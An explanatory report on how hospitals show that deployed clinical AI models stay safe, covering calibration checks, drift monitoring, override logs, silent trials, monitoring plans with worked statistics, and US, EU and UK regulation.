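# Calibration, drift monitoring and override logs as evidence that clinical AI is safe in use

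## What a deployed clinical model records and what each record can show

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses patient data to inform diagnosis, treatment or hospital operations. Risk scores, also called clinical prediction models, estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop one. Image readers mark or grade findings on scans and microscope slides. Text generators use large language models to draft notes, summarize charts or answer clinicians' questions.

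Developers mostly test clinical AI systems on past records, often from other hospitals. Once a hospital starts using a system, it has to show that the system works for its own patients, keeps working, and works when its own staff use it. The evidence usually comes from three kinds of record. Calibration checks compare predicted risks with how often the predicted outcome occurs. Monitoring checks for drift, which is a change after launch in the patients, the data or the link between data and outcome. Override logs record each time a clinician decided not to follow the system's recommendation. Systems that produce risk scores are the easiest to check in these ways, because each score is a number that can be compared with the later outcome.

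### One patient, from data to outcome

A hospital might run a deterioration model on its general wards. Every hour, the model estimates each inpatient's risk of deteriorating within the next 24 hours. If the predicted risk is at or above the decision threshold of 10%, the patient's nurse receives an alert to examine the patient and call the ward doctor.

The hospital is invented, but real programs are much like it. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a program at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California that computes a score every hour and triggers an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. Nurses working remotely screen the alerts before anyone contacts the ward. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*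 (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford Hospital's use of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the electronic-record company Epic. The index recalculates risk every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. At 65 points out of 100, it alerts both nurse and physician, who then meet and go through a checklist.

In the invented hospital, the patient in bed 12 is 71 and had bowel surgery two days ago. At 05:00 her predicted risk is 4%. By 06:00 somebody has entered a pulse of 112 and a breathing rate of 24, and the risk has risen to 13%. Her nurse opens the alert at 06:09, examines her and decides that pain is causing the fast pulse. The nurse gives her a painkiller, selects "no escalation" on the alert screen and types "pain" as the reason. At 15:20 the patient goes to the intensive care unit (ICU) with an infection.

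The first record in this sequence is the input data as they stood at 06:00, with the time of each measurement. The times matter as much as the values. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes logging a live model at the University Hospital of Bern that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22. A clinician could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in the patient, when it reflected stale data. The model's developers had tested for such an effect before launch and found only a minor one, but their test excluded the time points with missing measurements, where the problem occurs.

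Input data also reflect what staff already suspect. Doctors often order a lactate test because a patient worries them, so the order itself predicts trouble. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models using only administrative and care-team activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that use the full record.

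The next records are the score (13%, with the time and the model version) and the alert (who received it, and when they opened it). The nurse's "no escalation" is an override and is recorded in the override log with its reason. The last record is the ICU transfer, which is usually stored in a different system, so somebody has to link it to the 06:00 score afterwards.

Ordinary audit logs of electronic records track activity in the chart but not the use of a model. Noori and colleagues therefore propose a common format, MedLog, with one entry for each time a model runs. The nine fields in an entry are header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The first message opens the entry when the model starts, and later messages add the outcome and any feedback under the same identifier, so a failed run is still recorded. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging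 AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes a similar record for imaging, in which PACS-AI logs every run of a model and clinicians can mark whether they agree, correct the label and note the action that followed.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

An event is the outcome a model predicts. In the running example, it is death on the ward or direct transfer from the ward to an ICU. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to compare six deterioration scores. A label is the recorded outcome that the hospital checks a particular prediction against. For bed 12 at 06:00, the label is "yes" because the patient was transferred to an ICU within 24 hours.

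Outcome labels are less firm than they look because some record staff decisions, such as calling a rapid response team or transferring a patient to the ICU. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports 5,114 deterioration events in 111,346 hospitalizations, and 52.3% of them were rapid response calls. In a trial of CONCERN, a warning score built on nurses' documentation patterns, the risk of an unanticipated ICU transfer rose by 24.9%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* attributes the rise to timelier escalation. The risk of death fell in the same trial, but anyone using ICU transfer alone as the label would have concluded that patients were doing worse.

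Once the event and threshold are fixed, every admission falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the event occurred and whether any score reached the threshold. Here are 1,000 admissions to the example hospital, each counted once, with a threshold of 10%. Only scores from before the event count, or from before discharge if there was no event.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
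|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 120 |
| No alert | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who had an alert, here 30 of 50 (60%). Specificity is the share of the other patients who had no alert, here 860 of 950 (about 91%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by deterioration, here 30 of 120 (25%), so the nurse in the example sees three false alerts for every true one. These figures are invented but realistic. Edelson and colleagues tested the six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses, and 4.6% of the admissions ended in deterioration. At their high-risk thresholds, the scores flagged 8% to 17% of admissions and caught 48% to 76% of the deteriorations.

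Lowering the threshold would move patients from the bottom row to the top, which would catch more deteriorations but add false alerts. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If only 20 in 1,000 patients deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 12 true alerts and about 93 false ones, a positive predictive value of 11%. In practice, positive predictive value can differ widely between hospitals. At a cut-off of 97 on the machine-learning score eCARTv5, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* gives a value of 14.2%, while Edelson and colleagues found 23.3%.

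Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. In Edelson's data, at a cut-off of 54, the Epic Deterioration Index had a sensitivity of 53.7% when each admission counted once, and about 24% of its alerts were correct. When each score was compared with the following 24 hours, the figures were 24.2% and 14.5%. A hospital comparing its own sensitivity with a published figure needs to know which unit that figure uses.

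The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a single threshold. It measures discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 1,000 admissions contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not. An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the deteriorating patient has the higher score in 38,000 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROCs in Edelson's comparison ranged from 0.757 to 0.895. The Epic index reached 0.808, slightly below the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score, a points system that needs no computer.

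AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Bed 12 would then have a predicted risk of 0.13% and no patient in the hospital would trigger an alert, but the AUROC would still be 0.80.

A model's measured performance also depends on when in a patient's stay the scores were taken. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version of its sepsis model, but outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. In another evaluation that Yang and colleagues cite, the AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 after the researchers also dropped predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. Dropping predictions changes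 the mix of patients, so the gap does not cleanly measure how much the model's performance depended on its users' actions. Still, an AUROC of 0.47 is weak support for claiming that a model warns doctors of something they have not noticed. In a similar test, an updated version's AUROC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

### The claim behind each record

A hospital uses calibration to support the claim that "the risks are right for our patients". Checking calibration requires each patient's risk score and a label recording whether the patient deteriorated. About 13 in 100 patients with a predicted risk near 13% should deteriorate. A single outcome, such as the transfer from bed 12, can't show whether this holds, so the hospital needs data on many patients with similar scores.

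Monitoring supports the claim that a model's scores are still right. These models rely on correlations between patient data and outcomes, which can shift. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicted hospital admission from emergency department data. It lost accuracy when COVID-19 arrived, because the virus changed inputs such as breathing rate and the way patients reached the hospital. Hospitals often have to monitor the inputs and scores first, because outcomes can take a long time to come in.

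Override logs are meant to support the claim that "people catch the errors". This is the most ambitious of the three claims, as bed 12 shows. The log records an override with a sensible reason, but the alert was right and the nurse was wrong. Only the later outcome reveals this, and in a bare count of overrides it would pass for healthy skepticism. The log also omits any catches among the 20 patients whom the model missed, because they had no alert to override. If a nurse notices one of them in time, the catch appears only in the chart. Overrides can also serve as a monitoring signal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists clusters of them among the things that senior clinicians and safety teams should review.

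### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a clinical model safe may mean that its outputs are accurate, that the model and its users together decide well, or that patients come to less harm than they would without the model. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* frames the second meaning as whether physicians with AI do better than physicians alone. For the patient in bed 12, the output was accurate but the joint decision was bad. Her records cannot show whether she came to more harm than she would have in a hospital with no model.

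These meanings also diverge in real deployments. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a text generator that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final documentation. But a later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Correct recommendations can also do harm if they send more patients for referral than the clinic can see.

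Accuracy and benefit are only loosely linked in deterioration models. The Epic index was among the weakest scores in Edelson's comparison, but Gallo and colleagues estimated that a program using it at Stanford cut escalations (rapid response calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. They compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The estimate had a wide uncertainty range, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and there was no clear change in deaths. Kaiser's model catches only 49% of deteriorations at its threshold, but 30-day mortality after an alert was 16% lower in relative terms at hospitals where the program was running. That program also included rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock and had no other patients, so the lower mortality cannot be attributed to the model alone.

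Randomized trials are less encouraging. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled them and estimated that the odds of death with predictive alerts were 1.22 times those under standard care. The plausible range was 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts could substantially lower or raise the odds of death, and the reviewers had very low confidence in the estimate.

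Calibration and drift monitoring help show whether the outputs are accurate, and override logs help show whether the model and its users decide well together. All three provide little evidence about harm avoided, because measuring that requires a comparison with patients treated without the model. Kaiser had a comparison group while it was rolling out the program hospital by hospital, and Stanford had one in the patients just under the threshold. A hospital that has switched its model on for everyone and keeps only these three records has no comparison group.

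## Deciding before launch what has to be shown

The weeks before launch are a hospital's last good chance to see how a model performs when nobody acts on its output. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data, but the hospital hides the scores from clinicians so that care doesn't change. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients, which gives it a local baseline. Published figures cannot serve as that baseline because they come from other hospitals' patients and are often counted differently.

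A silent trial can also show what a model would add to its users' work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for UK imaging and cancer departments, includes a sample audit of a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Reviewers confirm and count the cases that the hidden AI result flagged but the radiologist's report missed, then divide that count by the total number of confirmed cases. If there were 200 confirmed cases, and the tool flagged 6 of the 10 that radiologists missed, this "enhanced detection rate" would be 3%.

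### A plan for the example hospital

Suppose the invented hospital admits 1,000 patients a month to its general wards and runs its deterioration model silently for five months. Of the 5,000 patients, 250 deteriorate, and the model's score reaches the threshold beforehand in 150 of those 250. These are the same proportions as in the earlier table of 1,000 admissions. Before launch, the hospital writes down the following.

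| What to fix | Entry for the deterioration model |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults on general wards; not children, maternity patients or patients receiving only comfort care |
| Event and counting | Death on the ward or direct ICU transfer; each admission counts once; only scores from before the event count |
| Baseline | Sensitivity 60%, positive predictive value 25%, alerts for 12% of admissions |
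| Limits | Sensitivity below 50%, positive predictive value below 20%, or alerts for more than 16% of admissions |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity over 12 months in patients aged 80 and over, and in surgical patients |
| Reviews | Every three months, and after any change to the model, the record system or laboratory methods |
| Owner | A named deputy medical director, with a named stand-in |
| Switching off | Sensitivity below 40% at a review, or no scores for four hours; nurses go back to the paper early warning score |

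A full plan would add limits for calibration, drift and overrides.

The entry on intended use matters because a tool can affect the care of patients it was not meant for. The College gives an illustrative case of a triage tool that moved abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool was not meant for children, but their scans went to the same list. A radiographer saw a bleed in a child's brain and told nobody, assuming the tool would flag it, and the report came several hours late. Checking the tool's accuracy in adults would not have revealed this problem.

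Reviews need triggers as well as scheduled dates. In another of the College's cases, a routine upgrade to a site's mammography software tripled the rate at which a breast-screening tool recommended recalling women, to nearly half of all studies. A hospital that waited for its next quarterly review could have had weeks of unnecessary recalls.

The hospital has to decide, on clinical rather than statistical grounds, how large a fall in the model's performance it could accept. A fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, for example, would mean five more patients a month who deteriorate without an alert.

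Statistics can help set the interval between reviews. The hospital expects 50 deteriorations a month. Even if the model's true sensitivity stayed at 60%, chance alone would push the measured figure below 50% in about 6% of months, so a year of monthly reviews would have a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm. With three months of data and 150 deteriorations, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.5% per review, but a real fall in sensitivity may go unnoticed for longer. Subgroups need longer periods because they have fewer deteriorations. If patients aged 80 and over account for 30 deteriorations in a quarter, a true sensitivity of 60% could easily be measured as anything from 42% to 78%, so the plan gives them 12 months.

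### Why the limits have to come first

Suppose 150 patients deteriorate in the first three months after launch, and 72 of them had an alert. Sensitivity is then 48%, which breaches the written limit.

Without a written limit, the people who chose the model can look for reasons why 48% is acceptable, and they will probably find some. For example, it may seem fair to exclude 18 of the 78 missed patients because they deteriorated within two hours of reaching the ward, before the model had a full set of measurements. This raises sensitivity to 72 of 132, or 55%, which is enough to pass only if the silent trial's baseline is left unchanged. But the silent trial included such patients too. If they made up 30 of its 100 missed cases, excluding them raises the baseline to 150 of 220, or 68%. With the same tolerance of 10 points, the limit becomes 58%, and the model's sensitivity is still below it.

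Choosing a measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. Suppose a model has become worse, and each of five measures has a 70% chance of crossing its limit. If the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would stay within its limit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real measures are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a team that picks its measure after seeing all five can often report a good result. A team that dislikes the model can likewise pick a measure that makes it look bad.

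A hospital that fixes a limit in advance must also decide how sure it needs to be that the limit has been crossed before it acts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes making each check a formal statistical test. Let M₀ be performance before launch, M₁ performance afterwards and τ the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. The test starts by assuming that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, and it raises an alarm only if the data would be surprising under that assumption.

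In the example, M₀ is 0.60 and τ is 0.10. With 250 deteriorations in the trial, 150 after launch and a false-alarm rate of 5%, measured sensitivity would have to fall to about 42% to trigger an alarm, so the observed 48% would pass. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects the model. A hospital could reverse that burden and keep using the model only if the data showed that any fall was within the tolerance. With so few events, though, an unchanged model would fail the reversed test about a third of the time. The simple rule in the table (act if the measured figure is below 50%) is stricter than the first test and more lenient than the second. All three are defensible, but they can lead to different decisions on the same 72 patients, so the plan has to name one.

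### Binding rules in the United States

Most binding US duties fall on manufacturers and apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes decision-support software from that category if it gives health professionals recommendations and lets them review the basis for each one, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a chest X-ray reader is a device. The status of a ward risk score depends on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion. The agency published a draft interpretation in 2019, changed it significantly in 2022 and revised it again in 2026 (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*). A hospital should ask its vendor to state in writing whether the product is a device under the 2026 version.

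Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA's database. Hospitals have a narrower duty that excludes malfunctions, and individual clinicians have none. These duties apply to recognized incidents, and a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 48% does not count as one. Neither does the case of bed 12, where the nurse dismissed a correct alert.

Manufacturers can also obtain permission for changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer sets out which modifications it intends to make, how it will make them and how it will assess their impact. If the FDA authorizes the device with this plan, later changes that stay within it need no new submission. In Price's example, the maker of software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could use such a plan to extend it to more smartphone cameras after testing them, but not to start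 selling it to patients, because that would change the intended use. A model used in a hospital can therefore change without any new FDA review, so the hospital's own plan should require notice of each new version and a fresh check against the baseline.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued that September, the FDA also asked how people measure performance after launch, including which measures they use, over what period, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The agency noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, so a hospital cannot claim to comply with it, but its questions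 make a reasonable checklist for a plan.

### Binding rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has more specific duties, but those for high-risk medical devices have not yet started. Medical software is high-risk under the Act if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. Four articles of the Act, whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bear on the records that a hospital keeps:

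- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to override its output or stop it.
- Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to give oversight to competent people with the authority to act, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
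- Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyze performance data under a post-market monitoring plan.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Article 72 is not in the delayed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify devices as high-risk are also delayed. In practice, Article 72 should therefore start to affect devices in August 2028 as well.

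Many systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully put one unit of a model on the EU market before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore launch a model in 2029 that nobody has had to assess against Article 12 or Article 14.

The amendment also softened the duties. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicated parts of the AI Act. Those parts may include the requirements on logging and design for oversight. The Commission has lost its power to impose a standard monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

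The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a proposal that would exempt medical devices from all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later restore some of them. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the overlap between the AI Act and device law on December 3, 2026. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Its position is not yet law. The EU's separate device regulations already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

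UK law also makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products after sale. Hospitals must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionizing radiation, and record the version in use and the year of installation. Under an NHS risk-management standard, they must also satisfy themselves that the supplier has a suitable monitoring system.

### Professional guidance

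Most of the Royal College's document is advice. It recommends that each department make one person responsible for monitoring and have them report regularly to the clinical director. It also advises departments to monitor how people use the tool, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The College lets each department set its own sample sizes and limits in proportion to the clinical risk.

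It does give one example, in which the rate of disagreement between the tool and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two successive audits. The department might then review the affected cases and monitor more closely until it understands the cause. A department that copies these figures also needs to decide how many cases to audit, because a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 in audits of 100 cases could well be chance, while a rise from 30 to 80 in audits of 1,000 almost certainly would not be.

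The closest US counterpart is joint guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health and technology organizations. CHAI (2025) announced it on September 17, 2025. Its seven elements include governance, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). The Joint Commission and CHAI call the guidance initial and high-level, and Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes it as non-binding. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*). The certificate goes to organizations, so it is not evidence that a particular model still works.

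### How much monitoring takes place

The widely repeated figure that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan is probably poor evidence of how many tools anyone actually monitors. Dolin and colleagues cite it from an earlier review, probably a 2024 study by Muralidharan and colleagues of reporting gaps in 692 FDA-authorized devices. If so, the figure counts only plans mentioned in public approval documents. A manufacturer may monitor a product without mentioning it there, and a hospital's own checks would not appear at all.

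The FDA's incident database is also a weak guide. Price cites a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction". The FDA had authorized more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026, so the absence of reports about a particular device is little evidence of its safety. Forty-three percent of AI device recalls occurred within a year of clearance, which is a reason to schedule the first reviews early.

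Price attributes the lack of monitoring largely to money. Insurers rarely pay for the necessary infrastructure, so poorer health systems may be unable to afford it, and richer ones may have little incentive to build it.

### What the vendor knows and what the hospital knows

The vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, where the model tends to fail, what will change in the next version and what other customers have complained about. The hospital knows its patients, their outcomes and what its staff did with the alerts. Calculating sensitivity requires both scores and outcomes. In the example, the vendor might see every score but not the ICU transfers. The hospital sees the transfers, but if the software stores only the scores that triggered alerts, the hospital cannot check whether patients with a predicted risk of 3% deteriorate about 3% of the time.

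Evidence is particularly lacking for subgroups of patients. In a study of 903 FDA-authorized devices that Price cites, fewer than a third reported performance by sex and fewer than a quarter by age. The vendor cannot always fill this gap later, because privacy rules may deny it access to data on patients' ethnicity or level of deprivation. The hospital often has those data but too few patients in each group, so the College suggests that departments contribute to national or multicenter studies instead of attempting subgroup analyses alone.

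In imaging, a third company may run the platform that connects the model to the hospital's systems, and that company may hold the usage logs. The College's list of questions for suppliers therefore covers who produces the monitoring data when several vendors are involved, whether the supplier tests performance again after updates, and whether it collects incidents from all its sites and reports them to customers. Without those incident reports, a hospital can't easily learn that an odd case it saw once has also occurred at twenty other sites. The hospital has the most leverage before it signs, so the contract is the place to secure these reports, advance notice of updates, and access to every score with its time and model version.

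## Checking whether predicted risks match what happens

At the end of its silent trial, the example hospital has five months of hidden scores and knows which patients deteriorated, so it can check the model's calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of calibration, from loosest to strictest: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

The hospital should compare each hourly score with what happened in the next 24 hours. Using each patient's highest score of the stay would tend to make the model appear to overestimate risk, because the highest of a hundred scores is partly due to chance. A simple alternative is to use only each patient's 08:00 score each day. Each deterioration is then compared with one score, as long as the patient was already on the ward at 08:00.

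The calculations are easier to follow with one score per patient. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three levels of risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 60 | 10% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 15% |

### Mean calibration

A model has mean calibration if its average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. Let p be a patient's predicted risk, and let y be 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is then

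O:E = Σy / Σp

where Σ means the sum over all patients. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates. In the table, the ratio is 150/150, or exactly 1.

The calibration intercept measures the same thing on a different scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds is written logit(p). An analyst fits the equation

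logit(observed risk) = a + logit(p)

to the data, where a is the intercept. It is the single shift in log-odds that would make the expected total match the observed one. The target is 0, and a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low. In the table, the intercept is 0, because the totals already match.

In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues test ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had a malignant tumor, but the predicted risks add up to only about 353, which gives an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1.23. The calibration intercept is 0.81, so correcting this underestimate means multiplying the predicted odds by about 2.2 (e to the power 0.81). That would raise a predicted risk of 10% to 20%.

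### Weak calibration

Weak calibration adds a second condition, that the risks are neither too extreme nor too modest. The analyst now fits

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(p)

where b is the calibration slope. The target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average.

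The slope for the 1,000 patients is 0.42 (95% confidence interval about 0.28 to 0.56) because, as the table shows, patients with a predicted risk of 5% had the event twice as often as predicted, and those with a predicted risk of 60% had it half as often. The two errors are 30 events each and cancel out in the total, so a hospital that reported only the O:E ratio would describe this model as perfect.

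Overfitting is a common cause of a low slope. If developers fit a complex model to too few patients, the model picks up chance patterns in those patients' data, and its predicted risks for new patients are too extreme. ADNEX, by contrast, has a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its risks is about right, and its main fault is that they are too low.

Some models have both faults. The 2019 paper describes a model for obstructed coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. When the model was applied to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, its predictions were too high (an intercept of −1.04) and too extreme (a slope of 0.63), even though the condition was more common there, at 44%, which might suggest the model would underestimate risk. A hospital therefore can't work out a model's calibration for its own patients from how common the condition is locally.

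Published explanations of these numbers sometimes reverse their meaning. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, an evaluation of a hospital model called MUST-Plus, describes an intercept above 0 as overestimation, the reverse of the definition above. A supplementary table in the 2024 guidance swaps the two meanings of the slope, although the main text states them correctly. Anyone unsure of the direction can look at a plot.

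### Moderate calibration

A model has moderate calibration if the predictions are right at every level of risk. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, write this as

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r, for every r from 0 to 1

where S is the score and Y the outcome. In words, 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event, and likewise at every other risk. The same definition works for any system that gives a probability, including a language model that states its confidence in an answer.

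Analysts check this level with a calibration curve, which plots the observed event rate against the predicted risk. If the two agree, the curve lies on the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where the curve is above the diagonal and overestimates it where the curve is below. The curve for the model in the table would start above the diagonal, meet it at 20% and end well below it. The curve for ADNEX is above the diagonal almost everywhere.

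The older of the two ways to draw the curve is to sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups of equal size (usually five or ten) and plot one point for each group. The curve's shape then depends on where the groups begin and end. On a general ward, where most risks are low, the top tenth of scores might run from 8% to 90%. A single point for that group cannot show whether the model is right at 10%, where the nurse gets an alert, and wrong at 60%.

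The alternative is smoothing, which avoids arbitrary groups. One method, loess, estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from patients with similar predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight. Another fits one flexible curve to all patients. With either method, the analyst still has to choose how much to smooth.

Each way of drawing the curve has a matching summary of the distance from the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses groups:

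ECE = Σ (n/N) × (absolute difference between mean predicted risk and observed rate)

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of patients in a group and N is the total. For the 1,000 patients, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the predictions are wrong by 6 percentage points on average. If the analyst had put all 1,000 patients in one group, the ECE would have been 0.

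The integrated calibration index (ICI) uses the smoothed curve:

ICI = (1/N) × Σ (absolute difference between p and o)

where the sum runs over patients, and o is the event rate that the curve shows at that patient's predicted risk. If the curve passes through the three observed rates in the table, the ICI is also 0.06.

| Measure | Target | 1,000 patients | ADNEX (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
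| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) |
| Intercept | 0 | 0.00 | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) |
| Slope | 1 | 0.42 | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 | 0.091 (0.072 to 0.117) |
| ICI | 0 | 0.06 | 0.094 (0.074 to 0.118) |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.63 | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |

ADNEX has excellent discrimination, but its predicted risks are further off on average than those of the invented model. The ECE and ICI also don't show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, which matters a great deal to patients. The 2024 guidance therefore treats the calibration curve, with confidence intervals, as the main tool and the summary numbers as optional.

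### How many patients a calibration check needs

Confidence intervals matter because parts of the curve often rest on very few patients. In the table, 30 of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% had the event. The 95% interval for their true rate is about 21% to 40%, so the model is clearly wrong there. With 3 events in 10 such patients, a curve without intervals would look the same, but the interval would be about 7% to 65%, and the prediction of 60% could be right.

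Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. With smaller datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. This minimum is a rule of thumb, and the 2024 guidance refers to newer methods that calculate the sample size for a particular model.

For most hospital models, the number of events limits how closely calibration can be checked. The example hospital's silent trial included 250 deteriorations, which is enough for one overall calibration curve but not for a reliable curve for patients aged 80 and over. That group has about 10 deteriorations a month, so the hospital would need 20 months to collect 200.

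The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio needs less data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) gives an approximate variance for its logarithm, which is (1 − event rate) divided by the number of events. With 250 events among 5,000 patients, a measured ratio of 1.00 has a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.13. With 50 events in a month at the same event rate, the interval is 0.76 to 1.31, so a monthly check would detect only large errors.

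These intervals reflect random variation in the hospital's own sample. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also include the random variation from building the model, since different training patients would have produced a different model. In their case study, variation from model building accounted for 78% of the total uncertainty in the slope. A hospital judging one finished product can reasonably leave it out, because it will use only that model.

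The ICI also tends to come out too high in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model's estimated curve will stray above and below the diagonal by chance, and the ICI counts every deviation as error because it ignores the sign. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) demonstrates this by testing a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on random samples of different sizes. The average ICI was 0.013 with 500 patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfect model would have scored about 0.012 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small samples was noise. The paper's best correction reduced the 500-patient figure to 0.0067, which is much closer to the 32,000-patient figure but still too high.

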